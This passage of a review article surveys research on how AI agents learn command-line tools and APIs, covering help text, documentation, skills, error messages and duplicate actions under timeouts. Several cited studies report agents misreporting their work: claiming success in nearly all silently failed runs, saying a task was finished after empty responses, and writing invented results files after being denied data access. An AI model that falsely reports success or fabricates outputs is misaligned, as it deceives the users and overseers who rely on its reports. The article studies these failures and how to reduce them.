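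The argument is strongest for very large tools. Poehnelt, in *The MCP Abstraction Tax*, describes a CLI with more than 700 commands, where the agent starts from `--help`, finds the right service and prints a single schema. A catalogue for the same API would either omit most of the operations or fill the context window with them. But a catalogue's server can also start with a few tools that search for the others. Poehnelt notes that FastMCP 3.1, a toolkit for building MCP servers, includes one tool for searching and another for fetching schemas. He warns that this could clash with scaffolding that has its own tool search.

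The main evidence for ordinary flags is the `podctl` test, where they were cheaper and more reliable than JSON. With flags, the help page lists every valid option, and the agent only has to match the request to the names. With JSON, the agent needs an extra command to get the schema, and must then write the syntax, nesting, field names and quoting correctly. When the shell rejected the JSON, the agents tried temporary files, variables and other encodings. They wrote 7 to 14 times as many output tokens as with flags, and output tokens are the most expensive kind.

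The `podctl` task was also nested. A second `--service-name` starts a new service, and the flags after it belong to that service. Every model followed this rule, so flags can express at least a moderate amount of nesting.

Readers of Poehnelt's post on the discussion site Hacker News objected that it contained no measurements. One suspected that an agent would use more tokens on such an unusual design than on a conventional CLI. Another had watched Claude struggle to answer code review comments through GitHub's API. This reader then had Claude write a few small commands for the task, and the results improved immediately.

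The test doesn't settle the matter for a program like `gws`, because it covered one invented program and most of the overhead JSON added was specific to PowerShell. It is good evidence against replacing flags with JSON, but little evidence on whether a program should print its schema. The two sides also disagree less than their headlines suggest. Poehnelt recommends that existing programs keep their convenient flags and add JSON next to them, and Microsoft doesn't object to an optional `--json`. Even `gws` has hand-made shortcuts for common jobs like sending an email, according to InfoQ's *Google Workspace CLI* (2026).

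### Is one page of reference enough?

Most new commands resemble old ones, so it's hard to tell how much an agent learned from the help text and how much it already knew. Deja (2026), in *tok*, tested a notation that the models had not met before. tok describes business processes, meaning who does what and in which order. The standard notation for this, BPMN, stores its flowcharts as XML, a verbose text format that models know from training. tok uses one short line per statement. Part of a watering routine might look like this:

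```
service read "Read the soil sensor"
xor dry "Is the soil dry?"
service water "Water the bed"
end done "Finished"
flow read -> dry
flow dry -> water "yes"
flow dry -> done "no"
flow water -> done
```

In the file format tok, the keyword `xor` marks a choice between two paths, and a checking program reports each fault in a file with its line number. Although tok is not a command, a model learns it in a similar way. It reads a short reference, makes an attempt and uses the error messages to correct it. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026) sets the same kind of problem with unfamiliar programming languages, giving the agent only the official documentation and a place to run code.

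Deja gave four models 87 written descriptions of processes, 42 from one collection and 45 from another, and asked for a valid file for each. Two of the models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, and the other two, gpt-oss 120B and Beam, have downloadable weights. There were three conditions:

- Page and messages: the model got a one-page reference with a worked example. Software checked each answer and sent back the errors and warnings, for up to four attempts. The model had no tools.
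- Short skill: the model worked as an agent with up to 12 calls to the model. A skill is an instruction document for agents, and this one had about 180 words plus the reference page. The only tool was the checker, which the agent could run when it chose.
- Long skill: this was the same kind of agent with the skill document that came with tok, about 1,950 words long. It had more tools and had to fetch the reference page through one of them.

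The table gives the share of valid tok files and the average number of tokens per run for the collection of 42:

| Model | Page and messages | Short skill | Long skill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98.8%, 7,700 | 100%, 17,400 | 100%, 39,500 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97.6%, 13,600 | 100%, 28,300 | 97.6%, 72,900 |
| Beam | 96.4%, 13,500 | 100%, 35,900 | 100%, 59,400 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 85.7%, 11,700 | 97.6%, 35,700 | 88.1%, 76,100 |

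With only the page and the checker's messages, the models wrote valid files for 91.1% to 100% of the other 45 descriptions. So one page plus a checker can teach these models to write valid files in a small new notation most of the time. The study can't show how much the checker contributed, because it didn't test the page without the messages.

The agent conditions increased token use more clearly than success. The short skill used 1.8 to 3.2 times as many tokens as the page and messages. It produced at least as many valid files with every model, and gpt-oss 120B appeared to gain the most, but no gain was statistically significant once Deja corrected for the number of comparisons. The costs were small. On the first collection, a Sonnet run cost 1.6 cents with the page and messages and 2.4 cents with the short skill.

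The long skill used 1.7 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the short one, without producing more valid files. Deja attributes this to the reference page, which every turn includes once the agent has fetched it. The page can't be the whole explanation, since the short skill also sends it with every turn. The longer instructions, the additional tools and the extra turn for fetching the page probably account for much of the difference. Deja has since rewritten the skill that comes with tok to resemble the short one. Progressive discovery saves tokens when most pages go unread, as in the greenhouse example, but a page that every task needs is better placed in the instructions.

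Familiarity with a format still helped somewhat. With a one-page reference for BPMN XML, all four models wrote valid XML for every description. On the first collection, Sonnet used 25% fewer tokens for tok than for XML because tok files are shorter, but gpt-oss 120B used nearly 80% more for tok because it needed more attempts.

A valid file can also describe the wrong process. Deja compared the order of activities in each file with a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The tok files averaged between 0.42 and 0.55 on the first collection and between 0.33 and 0.43 on the second. Valid XML files did no better, so the notation doesn't explain the low scores. Some of the shortfall may reflect reasonable differences in interpretation, since each description had only one reference answer.

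Two side results bear on how to write instructions and schemas. The long skill for XML allowed the model to justify a warning instead of fixing it, and only 83.3% of Sonnet's XML files were valid on the first collection. With the short skill, which required it to fix every warning, 100% were valid. In the other result, Beam's calls to the XML checker nearly always arrived without the document. Deja traced this to a parameter's name, a problem that more documentation would not have fixed. When the parameter was called `xml`, the document was usually missing, but after Deja renamed it `text`, the document arrived in all three trial calls.

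Deja designed tok and wrote the reference pages. Most conditions ran only once per description. The conditions also differed in several ways at once, so the study can't isolate the effect of giving a model tools.

### Where learning from help goes wrong

An agent may never open the help page if it thinks it can guess the command. For the greenhouse task, it might reasonably try `hothouse water --bed B4 --duration 15m` first. Many programs would accept something like this, but `hothouse` takes the bed by position and has no `--duration` option. A person learns this once, but an agent normally starts each new conversation without the help text it read in the last one, as another commenter on Poehnelt's post pointed out.

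A wrongly guessed flag is harmless if the program rejects it, but it can do harm if the flag exists and means something else. In `tar`, which bundles files into an archive, `-f` introduces the archive's file name. In the sample help page from PatternFly, `-f` forces a deployment to go ahead despite conflicts. An agent that typed `-f` there to name a file would unintentionally override a safety check.

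Help pages can also be too long to use. The scaffolding may cut off long output, including the flag the agent needs. skills.sh advises against printing the whole manual at once and recommends giving each subcommand its own page. Schemas have the same problem because they often refer to other schemas by name. `gws schema` has an option that expands all these references, which saves further lookups but can make the output much longer.

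An agent can search a long help page instead of reading it all. Copilot did this with the special help page for `mx`, which was about 200 lines long. MemNexus then cut the page to 129 lines so that an agent could read it whole. Searching works only if the agent knows which word the page uses. For example, `hothouse water --help | grep duration` finds nothing because the page calls the duration "watering time".

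The documentation may also describe a different version of the program. The text printed by `--help` comes with the program and usually matches it, but web pages, skill files and the model's own memory may not. In March 2026, for example, Poehnelt described a command, `gws mcp`, that made `gws` available as an MCP server. The developers later removed the command, but in June InfoQ still listed an MCP server among the program's features. An agent that relied on either article would try a command that no longer existed. It would get an error in that case, but it might not notice a changed default.

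Agents don't reliably resolve such conflicts. In a test of documentation with contradictory pages, Mastykarz (2026) found that coding agents often noticed the contradiction but still followed the wrong page, which used extra tokens or broke the software they were building. An operator can reduce the risk by telling the agent to trust the installed program's help over other sources.

Sometimes the help is accurate but incomplete, and the agent has to experiment. In *SpecFirst* (2026), an agent studies an existing program before a second step writes a new version of it. The agent runs the program with missing arguments, malformed input and unusual combinations of flags, and records the output, error messages and exit codes, which documentation tends to leave out. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), the tools have meaningless names such as `fn_b2b9` and no descriptions, so the agent has to find out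 what they do by trying them, within a limited number of actions. Agents often kept searching exhaustively even when the map they had built already showed the next step.

An agent can reasonably experiment with a program that only reads files or prints text, but trying `hothouse`'s `water` command to see what its flags do would water the plants.

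## When do agents read documentation, and what kind helps?

Coding agents read documentation in about half of their sessions, and most of what they read is written for agents. They also tend to stop looking up a tool once they have used it successfully, which causes problems when the tool changes.

### What coding agents read

Gao and Chen (2026), in *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, analyzed 557 real coding sessions from *SWE-chat* (2026), a dataset to which developers contributed their sessions with agents such as Claude Code and Codex. They counted every time an agent read, searched, edited or created a document in the project's repository, where its files are kept. There were 3,033 such interactions. The table shows a selection of document types:

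| Type of document | Share of interactions |
| --- | --- |
| Instruction files for agents | 35.4% |
| Agents' own working notes | 25.1% |
| Task descriptions and requirements | 9.9% |
| READMEs | 6.5% |
| API references | 1.3% |
| Troubleshooting guides | 0.4% |

An instruction file, often named `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, contains directions for agents working on the project, such as which command runs the tests. Working notes are plans and logs that an agent writes for its own use. Together, instruction files and working notes make up 60.5% of interactions.

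Nearly half of all interactions were writing, though. Instruction files and notes made up 57.4% of reads and searches, or about half after Gao and Chen adjusted for oversampling the less common agents. API references made up 2.3%. The figure for working notes is provisional because a language model sorted the ambiguous files and nobody checked its labels.

Agents seldom turned to documentation first when something went wrong. Gao and Chen found 2,034 episodes in which a test, build or tool call failed, and the agent's first move was to read documentation in only 5.4% of them. More often, it read code (31.0%), retried the same action (19.9%) or edited something directly (15.3%). It is unknown whether reading documentation worked better than the alternatives, because only 11 of those episodes had an observable outcome.

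Gao and Chen's figures are good evidence that agents rarely open a troubleshooting guide, but they don't cover how often agents read `--help` text. The study looked for files in the repository, so an agent that responded to an error by running `gh pr create --help` would not count as having read documentation. It also could not observe web pages or the instruction files that the scaffolding loads automatically at the start. Leaving out help text could matter because more than 45% of tool calls in *SWE-chat* are shell commands, although most of those handle files or run the version-control program `git`.

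### Why experienced agents stop checking

An agent that has just used a tool has less reason to look it up again. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, tested what happens when the tool has changed in the meantime. They built a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differed in one detail. There were two kinds of change:

- **Fields or values.** The calendar's `attendees` field became `guests`, for example, or the priorities "urgent" to "low" became "p0" to "p3".
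- **Meanings.** A number kept its range but changed its meaning. Priority 1 might be the highest in one version and the lowest in the other.

After the changes, if an agent sent a request in the old form, the service ignored any field it did not recognize and returned the same reply as for a correct request.

In a typical run, the agent first completed one task, such as scheduling a meeting, and then received a similar one in the same conversation. The service stayed the same between the two tasks for agents with valid experience and switched to the other version for agents with outdated experience. A third group got only the final task. All agents could search the current documentation at any time, and a program checked what the service had stored at the end. Across all its variations, the experiment had 12,624 runs with six models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Inkling, MiniMax-M3,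 Muse-Glimmer-30B and Qwen3.8-Flash.

The table gives the share of final tasks completed correctly:

| What the agent could find out | No experience | Valid experience | Outdated experience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incomplete documentation: a number's range but not its meaning | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Complete documentation, changed meaning | 88% | 100% | 42% |
| Complete documentation, changed field or value | 100% | 100% | 26% |
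| The same, with the current fields also in the tool definition | 100% | 100% | 49% |

When the documentation was incomplete, agents without experience had to guess how months were numbered. They always got the month right when January was month 1, but only 40% of the time when it was month 0. Experienced agents knew the numbering because the user had stated it in the earlier request. When the numbering changed, that knowledge was worse than none, because every experienced agent used the old numbering on its first attempt.

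The results with complete documentation are more surprising, because the agent could find the answer with one search or already had it in the prompt. In one run, the tool definition listed `guests`, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote `attendees` as it had before. The calendar stored an event with no participants, and the agent told the user that it had scheduled the event. The agent reported success in 347 of the 348 failed runs with complete documentation and outdated experience.

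Experienced agents failed because they stopped checking. When only the documentation listed the fields, agents without experience searched it in every run, while agents with experience, whether valid or outdated, searched it in at most 6% of runs. One GLM agent noticed that `duration_minutes` had disappeared from the tool definition and used it anyway: "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same."

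The success rate of agents with outdated experience fell as the number of earlier tasks in the conversation grew, from 46% with one task to 33% with three and 26% with ten.

### Which remedies worked

Xu and colleagues then tried to help the agents with outdated experience. The table shows success rates and the average number of turns per task. A dash means they did not test that combination.

| Remedy | Complete documentation | Incomplete documentation |
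| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46%, 4.0 turns | 23%, 4.8 turns |
| Version number and notice of an update | 50%, 3.9 turns | – |
| "Read the documentation first", in the system instructions | 29%, 4.0 turns | – |
| The same instruction, next to the request | 99%, 3.7 turns | 25%, 5.1 turns |
| "Read back the result and correct it" | 91%, 6.5 turns | 69%, 10.6 turns |
| The service returns the stored record after each change | 79%, 4.6 turns | – |

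Telling agents that the service had changed barely helped. Telling them to read the documentation made things worse when the instruction was in the system instructions, the general text at the start of the prompt. Agents followed it in the earlier task (98%) but rarely in the final one (4%), perhaps because they thought they had already done the reading. Placing the same instruction next to the user's request made every agent search the documentation. Searching solved the problem when the documentation had the answer but barely helped otherwise. When nothing had changed, the instruction made agents with valid experience use 40% more input tokens.

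**Read-back**, querying the stored result after an action to check it, was the only remedy that helped substantially with both complete and incomplete documentation. The agents still used the old form first, but then they saw an event without participants, or a task with the lowest priority, and corrected it. Read-back works with incomplete documentation because the agent compares the result with the user's request, which doesn't require a description of the tool. Agents using it took more than twice as many turns as an agent with valid experience, which needed 2.9 turns with complete documentation and 3.1 with incomplete.

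Some agents read back without being told to. Qwen3.8-Flash did so after every change and nearly always recovered. Among agents that used the old form in the runs with complete documentation and typed definitions, 94 of the 97 that then read back succeeded, and 183 of the 184 that did not read back failed.

Read-back depends on the service showing its state in a form the agent can interpret. The services in this experiment displayed priorities as words such as "Highest". If the task list had returned only `priority: 1`, an agent that believed 1 was the highest priority would have seen what it expected. The agent also has to act on what it sees. When the service returned the stored record automatically, 77 runs still failed, and in 59 of them the record showed the mistake but the agent did not try again.

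The tools in this experiment were typed functions like those an MCP server provides, not shell commands, and it's unclear whether a shell would make the problem better or worse. Most command-line programs reject flags they don't recognize, so a renamed flag would produce an error instead of a silent failure. But a changed unit or default would still go unnoticed, and an agent with a shell doesn't receive an updated definition with each request. The experiment also used very simple scaffolding and included no Claude, GPT or Gemini model.

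### Does official documentation help?

The terminal agents that Bechard and colleagues tested on ServiceNow, GitLab and ERPNext originally worked without documentation. In a further experiment, the researchers gave them a copy of each platform's official documentation as files they could search. The table shows success rates and average costs per task:

| Platform | Sonnet 4.6, without | Sonnet 4.6, with | Opus 4.6, without | Opus 4.6, with |
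| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ServiceNow | 73.6%, $0.78 | 67.3%, $1.10 | 79.1%, $1.94 | 81.2%, $1.60 |
| GitLab | 76.5%, $0.28 | 79.1%, $0.48 | 80.2%, $0.50 | 78.7%, $0.71 |
| ERPNext | 67.6%, $0.46 | 72.3%, $0.47 | 76.8%, $0.72 | 76.3%, $0.99 |
| All tasks | 72.7%, $0.56 | 71.8%, $0.76 | 78.7%, $1.22 | 79.2%, $1.19 |

Documentation made almost no difference overall, but with Sonnet it hurt on ServiceNow and helped on ERPNext. Bechard and colleagues compared Sonnet's runs to see why. ServiceNow's documentation is mostly for people who use the website, and its API pages list every operation without indicating which ones suit common jobs. Agents that read these pages chose needlessly complicated methods and used many of their calls to search. ERPNext's pages are organized by task, and each one covers a type of record, its fields and how to create it, which is close to what an agent needs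 for a request. The pages also gave the names of record types that agents could not easily have discovered by exploring.

This explanation is plausible but weakly supported. The pattern doesn't appear with Opus, which did slightly better with ServiceNow's documentation and slightly worse with ERPNext's. The researchers also note that the models probably already knew ServiceNow's API better than ERPNext's, and that their experiment can't separate the effect of this familiarity from that of the pages' style. The amount of text differed too, with about 61,000 pages for ServiceNow and 5,400 for ERPNext. Some of the differences are also small enough to be due to chance.

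In *A Decade in a Day*, Wu, Tao and Guo (2026) ran a similar test on 368 tasks in eight desktop applications, including the Calc spreadsheet, the image editor GIMP and the mapping program QGIS. The agents controlled the applications by writing code. In half of the runs, they also had offline copies of the official documentation and were told to consult them when unsure. With the documentation, the success rate rose by 1.4 percentage points for Kimi K2.5, but fell by 1.1 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.7 for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 1.9 for Claude Opus 4.6.

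With the added library, Haiku's share of tokens spent on exploration, such as consulting references and probing the application, rose from 28.8% to 36.2%, and Kimi's rose from 24.1% to 32.5%. Both agents already had some reference material without the library, so the test measures only the value of adding more.

Wu and colleagues concluded that a better interface would help more than a better manual. They built ANIS, a program that works out what an installed application can do and generates commands for it. Agents learn these commands by progressive discovery, and each full description includes a usage example. Where possible, each command that changes a property is paired with one that reads it. With DeepSeek, success rose from 68.5% to 72.3% and tokens per task fell by 73%. Adding ten commands that bundled common sequences of steps raised success to 74.5%. The generated commands did worse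 than ordinary code in Blender and FreeCAD, partly because ANIS had missed some operations.

When the researchers banned commands that read the application's state, the success rate fell from 72.3% to 60.3%. This fits the read-back results, although agents also use these commands to look at a file before changing it. But checking did not always lead agents to catch or fix errors. Among earlier runs in which agents wrote code, Wu and colleagues found 581 where the agent reported success but the saved file was wrong. The agent had read the file back in 416 of these.

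### Information the agent can't get elsewhere

Documentation seems to help most when it contains information the agent lacks and can't easily find. *Agent-Diff* (2026), which tests agents on the APIs of business services, gives an example from the file-storage company Box. In July 2025, Box introduced an API for Hubs, its feature for organizing shared content, too late to be in the training data of most of the tested models. Without documentation, Claude Haiku 4.5 tried a different feature called Collections, got empty responses and reported that it had finished. With documentation, it used the right operations and completed the task.

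Arman and Molybog (2026), in *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*, wrote three small programs whose code did not reveal the intended behavior. One decided who could access a resource by applying the first matching rule in a list, but it was meant to apply the rule with the highest priority. They asked a small model to add a function to each program that followed the intended behavior. With only the code, the model failed all three attempts on each program. With a description of that behavior as well, it succeeded every time. When the code was readable and the description only restated it, the model did equally well without the description.

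For real software bugs, descriptions also helped only when the agent could not see the file it had to fix. In that case, a good description raised the average share of tests passed from 8% to 71%. The length of a description mattered little. In another test, a 38-word description and a 664-word one with the same five facts worked equally well, but leaving out facts lowered the score accordingly.

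An agent normally runs an installed command without reading its source code, so this case is probably closer to that of the hidden file. Help text may therefore be more useful than a written summary of a project's code, but Arman and Molybog did not test commands.

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *NovelAPIBench*, looked at which parts of the documentation do the work. They collected 1,670 Python tasks, each of which needs a function that is new or has recently changed. A small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, had failed each task three times without help. It then got one attempt with different pieces of information about the function:

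| Information supplied | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| Description of how the function behaves | 3.2% |
| Name and parameters | 43.0% |
| Source code | 50.0% |
| Usage examples | 67.2% |
| Examples, name and parameters | 69.5% |
| All of the above | 71.4% |

Examples were the most useful single item, beating the name and parameters by 18 to 25 points with all six models in the study. A description explains what a function does but may not show how to call it. Adding parameters to the examples raised success from 61.2% to 71.4% when an existing function had changed, possibly because an example may not use the changed parameter. For entirely new functions, the gain was less than one point.

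Success dropped when the model received the top five search results instead of the information for the right function, even on tasks where the results included that function. Irrelevant pages may therefore do harm even when the search also finds the right one, which could partly explain the trouble with a library of 61,000 pages. These small models could not run their code and correct it, so an agent that can might depend less on getting the right page the first time.

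### Instruction files and skills

Gao and Chen suggest that projects should prioritize instruction files, because agents interact with them about 27 times as often as with API references. But frequent use doesn't show that the files help, and experiments have found little benefit so far.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) compares four coding agents with and without AGENTS.md files on real software problems. Developer-written files raised the success rate slightly and files written by a language model lowered it slightly, but neither difference was statistically significant. Both kinds made the agents take more steps, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) puts the added cost at roughly 20%. The agents generally followed the instructions. They ran more tests and explored more of the code, but this did not help them solve more problems.

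A smaller study, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), also detected no benefit to correctness in 288 runs on three Python projects, though it was too small to rule out a gain of several points. One way of supplying the files reduced how often agents ran the full test suite unnecessarily, so an instruction file may save some work without changing the outcome.

The agents in these experiments could read the code, which already contained much of the information in a general instruction file. An instruction file can help more when it describes a command-line tool that the agent doesn't know exists. Alderson's few lines about his Linear program do this, though he did not measure their effect.

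There is stronger evidence for skills, which an agent can load when a task requires them. In *SkillsBench* (2026), curated skills raised success by 18.2 to 24.8 percentage points in three configurations. Skills that agents wrote for themselves lowered it by 8.1 to 11.5 points compared with no skill.

The agents in Bechard and colleagues' study did benefit from their own notes. Besides the modest gains in success, the notes cut the average cost of a task by 43.7% on ServiceNow and 23.9% on ERPNext, though it rose slightly on GitLab. These results may differ from those in *SkillsBench* because of when the agents wrote the notes. In *SkillsBench*, one agent wrote the skill without solving the task, and another then used it. Bechard and colleagues' agents took notes from their own trial and error as they worked. They found, for example, that the ERPNext setting `so_required=1` allows invoices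 without a sales order, the opposite of what its name suggests.

An agent may also fail to load a skill it has. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), Claude completed 55.4% of tasks when it had to load all the curated skills and 51.2% when it could choose which to load. Skills can also conflict with the project's own context. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) cites a benchmark of skills in software repositories that found limited gains, and some losses where such conflicts occurred.

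### Which advice rests on tests?

Experiments now support the advice to include usage examples in help text, though they tested small models calling Python functions, not agents running commands. The advice to state units and explain what numbers mean also has good support. In *Experience Rot*, every agent told to read incomplete documentation did so, but only 25% succeeded. A command should also print what it has stored, because changing the services to report what they had stored raised success from 45% to 79%.

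Much of the other advice about help text, such as how to order sections and how long a page should be, is still based on intuition. It is also unclear whether links between pages help. Gao and Chen never saw an agent follow a link from one document to another, but MemNexus found in an informal test that a short "see also" helped. Gao and Chen also saw no agent explicitly check its code against documentation, but they could not observe the model's reasoning, where this could have happened. They suggest including examples that an agent can run, but only as an idea to test.

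The evidence supports leaving general descriptions of the project out of instruction files, because they add cost without a detectable gain. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* recommends including only specific instructions that the code doesn't already provide. This is reasonable given the results, but the study did not test files trimmed in that way. A reminder to look something up probably works better next to the request than in an instruction file. Xu and colleagues tested this with system instructions, which the agent also receives at the start.

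It's reasonable to have a person select or review **skills** and to tell the agent explicitly which ones to load. Skills also need maintenance. When agents in *Experience Rot* saved a script and a note for later use, 92% of the notes recorded the field or value that later changed. Agents performed 30 percentage points worse with outdated notes and scripts than with valid ones. For ordinary memory files the drop was 27 points, and adding the service's version number reduced it only to 20.

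Adding a step to the skill that tells the agent to read back the stored result may help. Xu and colleagues replaced the agent's earlier task with one they had written, in which the agent checked the stored result. In the next task, 84% of agents with outdated experience also checked, compared with 30% when the earlier task was their own, and success rose from 46% to 88%. The researchers placed this example in the conversation, so whether agents would copy it from a skill file is untested.

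## What does an agent do with an error message?

When an error message includes a next step, an agent usually takes it if it can. When the message doesn't include one, the agent has to decide whether to correct the command, repeat it or stop, and it often decides wrongly. Failures that produce no message are the hardest to recover from.

### One command, three messages

The `--flow` flag of `hothouse`, the invented greenhouse program, accepts only low, medium and high. Suppose a user wants the tomatoes watered gently, and the agent types this without reading the help page:

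```
$ hothouse water B4 --minutes 15 --flow gentle
```

The least useful reply would be:

```
error: invalid argument
```

Any of the three values could be at fault. The agent will probably change one of them and try again, since agents seldom turn to documentation first after a failure. A better message names the flag:

```
error: invalid value 'gentle' for --flow
```

Now the agent can leave the bed and the time alone, but it still has to guess a replacement. It might try `soft` or `25%`, and each wrong guess costs a turn. The third version removes the guessing:

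```
error: invalid value 'gentle' for --flow
allowed values: low, medium, high
example: hothouse water B4 --minutes 15 --flow low
```

The last two lines are an **error hint**, the part of an error message that gives the next thing to try. The agent will probably run the command with `low`. But the program has no information about which level the user wanted, so the agent should copy the form of the example and choose the value itself.

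An error message probably helps an agent most when it lists the allowed values. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) had two small models play 50 text-based games, with at most four model calls per game. Adding the location of the mistake, the rejected value and the allowed alternatives to the feedback raised the success rate by 44 percentage points for one model and 42 for the other. The location and rejected value alone were hardly better than the raw error. Feedback in plain prose worked about as well as feedback in JSON.

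Stronger models may not need this help if they already have a description of the tool. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (Xu and Wu, 2026) made one tool call fail in each of 168 scenarios and gave five OpenAI models different error texts. When a failure came from a mistake in the call itself, such as a wrong unit or a missing field, agents recovered in 79% to 99% of runs, and the text "Operation failed." worked about as well as any other. Those agents had the tool definitions in their prompt, but an agent at a shell may not have read the help page.

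Malformed commands may also be rare with familiar programs. Bin and colleagues found that few command failures on four benchmarks came from bad syntax, wrong paths, missing permissions or bad arguments. They tested one model in one scaffolding. An unfamiliar program would probably cause more of these errors.

### Five kinds of failure

The right response depends on the kind of failure:

| Failure | Example | Sensible next step |
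| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong syntax | `invalid value 'gentle' for --flow` | Correct the command and run it again |
| Missing object | `no bed with code 'B9'` | List the beds, or ask the user |
| Missing permission | `this account may not open vents` | Log in if the user has supplied credentials, otherwise stop and report |
| Temporary fault | `greenhouse busy` | Wait, then run the same command |
| Timeout | `no reply after 30 seconds` | Find out whether the action happened before repeating it |

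Agents don't reliably tell these apart. In Xu and Wu's test, agents that hit a rate limit could have succeeded by repeating the call. They recovered in 5% of runs when the message gave only the cause, but in 59% when it read "Operation failed.", presumably because nothing in that text discouraged another attempt.

### Where the error appears in the conversation

The effect of guidance can depend on where the model reads it. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, wrote one sentence of guidance for each of three kinds of error. The model was to expect a retry to succeed after a temporary fault, call again with the corrected value after a fixable mistake, and tell the user about an unrecoverable error. They wrote none for ambiguous errors, such as a missing file, because the right response depends on the task.

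They compared five ways of presenting a failure:

| Condition | Failed call and its error | Guidance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error only | Kept | None |
| Guidance in result | Kept | At the end of the tool's error |
| Replaced by note | Removed | In a note, normally added to the user's request |
| Kept, with new message | Kept | In a note in a new user message |
| Removed, with new message | Removed | In a note in a new user message |

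The note described the failed call and repeated the error. It appeared in the position of a user's message, although software had written it.

The first study used 60 invented scenarios with read-only tools, such as one for checking a flight. Each cell below gives the share of correct next actions with the error only, with guidance in the result, and with the error replaced by a note:

| Model | Temporary fault | Fixable mistake | Unrecoverable |
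| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37%, 43%, 100% | 48%, 87%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0%, 8%, 100% | 2%, 100%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98%, 98%, 100% | 98%, 93%, 100% | 2%, 10%, 0% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12%, 23%, 100% | 80%, 100%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30%, 97%, 100% | 13%, 87%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 33%, 100%, 100% | 38%, 100%, 98% | 100%, 100%, 100% |

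Most models gave up too easily when they saw only the error, but Llama-3.1-8B kept calling a tool that could not work. Adding the sentence "Do not call any tool again." never made it stop. It did stop in 59 of 60 cases when the failed call stayed in the conversation and a new user message followed.

The second study therefore tested that arrangement on 13 models with downloadable weights and 3 to 70 billion parameters. Keeping the failed call and adding a new message beat replacing the call with a note by 3.9 points among the smaller models and 5.3 among the larger ones. Nearly all of this advantage came from the Llama models, and the two arrangements were about equal for the others. Llama-3.3-70B stopped after an unrecoverable error in 95% of cases when given only the error, 2% when a note replaced the failed call, and 100% when the new message was added. Removing the failed call but keeping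 the new message lowered the score by 3.8 points among the smaller models and 1.9 among the larger ones, which was within the range the researchers had defined in advance as equivalent.

They also injected errors into recorded sessions of a coding agent, using one model from each size group. Compared with the error alone, the new message raised the share of correct actions by 34 percentage points for both models, to 56% and 58%.

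In the third study, software had to detect and classify the errors before adding the new message. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with deliberate tool failures, this raised success by 14.2 points with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points with two larger ones. It made no measurable difference on Loud/Quiet, a set of 24 longer tasks. The software gave the right guidance for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's errors and the wrong guidance for 3.9%. A version that was given the exact kind of each fault did 17 to 19 points better, even though it put its guidance in the tool's result. A command's developer usually knows why it failed, so the command's error message is a good place to state the kind of failure.

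In a small test, Woo and colleagues checked whether a coding agent would report that a data service had denied it access. Without guidance, the agent wrote a results file in two of six runs with one model and three of six with another, and the contents were necessarily invented. With guidance, it reported the problem in all 12 runs and wrote no file.

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, March 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source agent that also uses guidance by type of error. Its scaffolding at first answered every error with a generic "try again". It now recognizes six types: permission errors, missing files, failed edits, syntax errors, rate limits and timeouts. After a failed edit, for example, it sends a message that the file has changed and that the model should reread it before retrying. It sends at most three such reminders. Bui writes that this "substantially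 improved recovery rates" but reports no figures or controlled comparison for it.

### Did it happen? The timeout problem

Suppose the agent runs `hothouse water B4 --minutes 15` and gets `no reply after 30 seconds`. The request may have been lost, it may still be on its way, or the greenhouse may have watered the bed and only the reply was lost. In the last two cases, if the agent repeats the command, the bed gets 30 minutes of water.

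Some commands are safe to repeat because they are **idempotent**, meaning that running them twice has the same effect as running them once. For example, `hothouse heat 21` always sets the target temperature to 21 degrees. The `water` command isn't idempotent, because it adds more water each time it runs.

An **idempotency key** makes such a command safe to repeat. The key is a label for one intended action, and the agent might send it as `--request-id tomatoes-june12`. The greenhouse records the keys it has handled. If a second request arrives with the same key, the greenhouse returns the first result and doesn't water again. The retry must carry exactly the same key. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes software that ensures this by computing the key from the agent's identity, the action, its contents and a time window.

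Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how often agents duplicate actions, in 25,930 runs with nine models and six simulated services, including billing and email. The table shows the results for the six strongest models:

| What happened | Runs with a duplicate |
| --- | --- |
| The action succeeded but the reply got lost | 0.5% |
| The action succeeded but the server reported an error | 8% |
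| The request was still on its way after the timeout | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% |

These models nearly always checked whether a request had taken effect before retrying it, which works when only the reply is missing. If the request is still on its way, the check finds nothing, and the agent can't tell the delay from a lost request. It then sends another, and both take effect. Li proves that checking alone can't prevent this unless the agent knows how long a request might take.

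Waiting helps if the delay is short and known. When the delay was fixed at 90 seconds, agents that waited two minutes before checking took the right number of actions in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, agents that waited an hour did so in only 84%. Offering an idempotency key on every action that needed one cut duplicates from 28% to 4%, because agents used the keys in 98% of runs. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key out of the first attempt or changed it on the retry.

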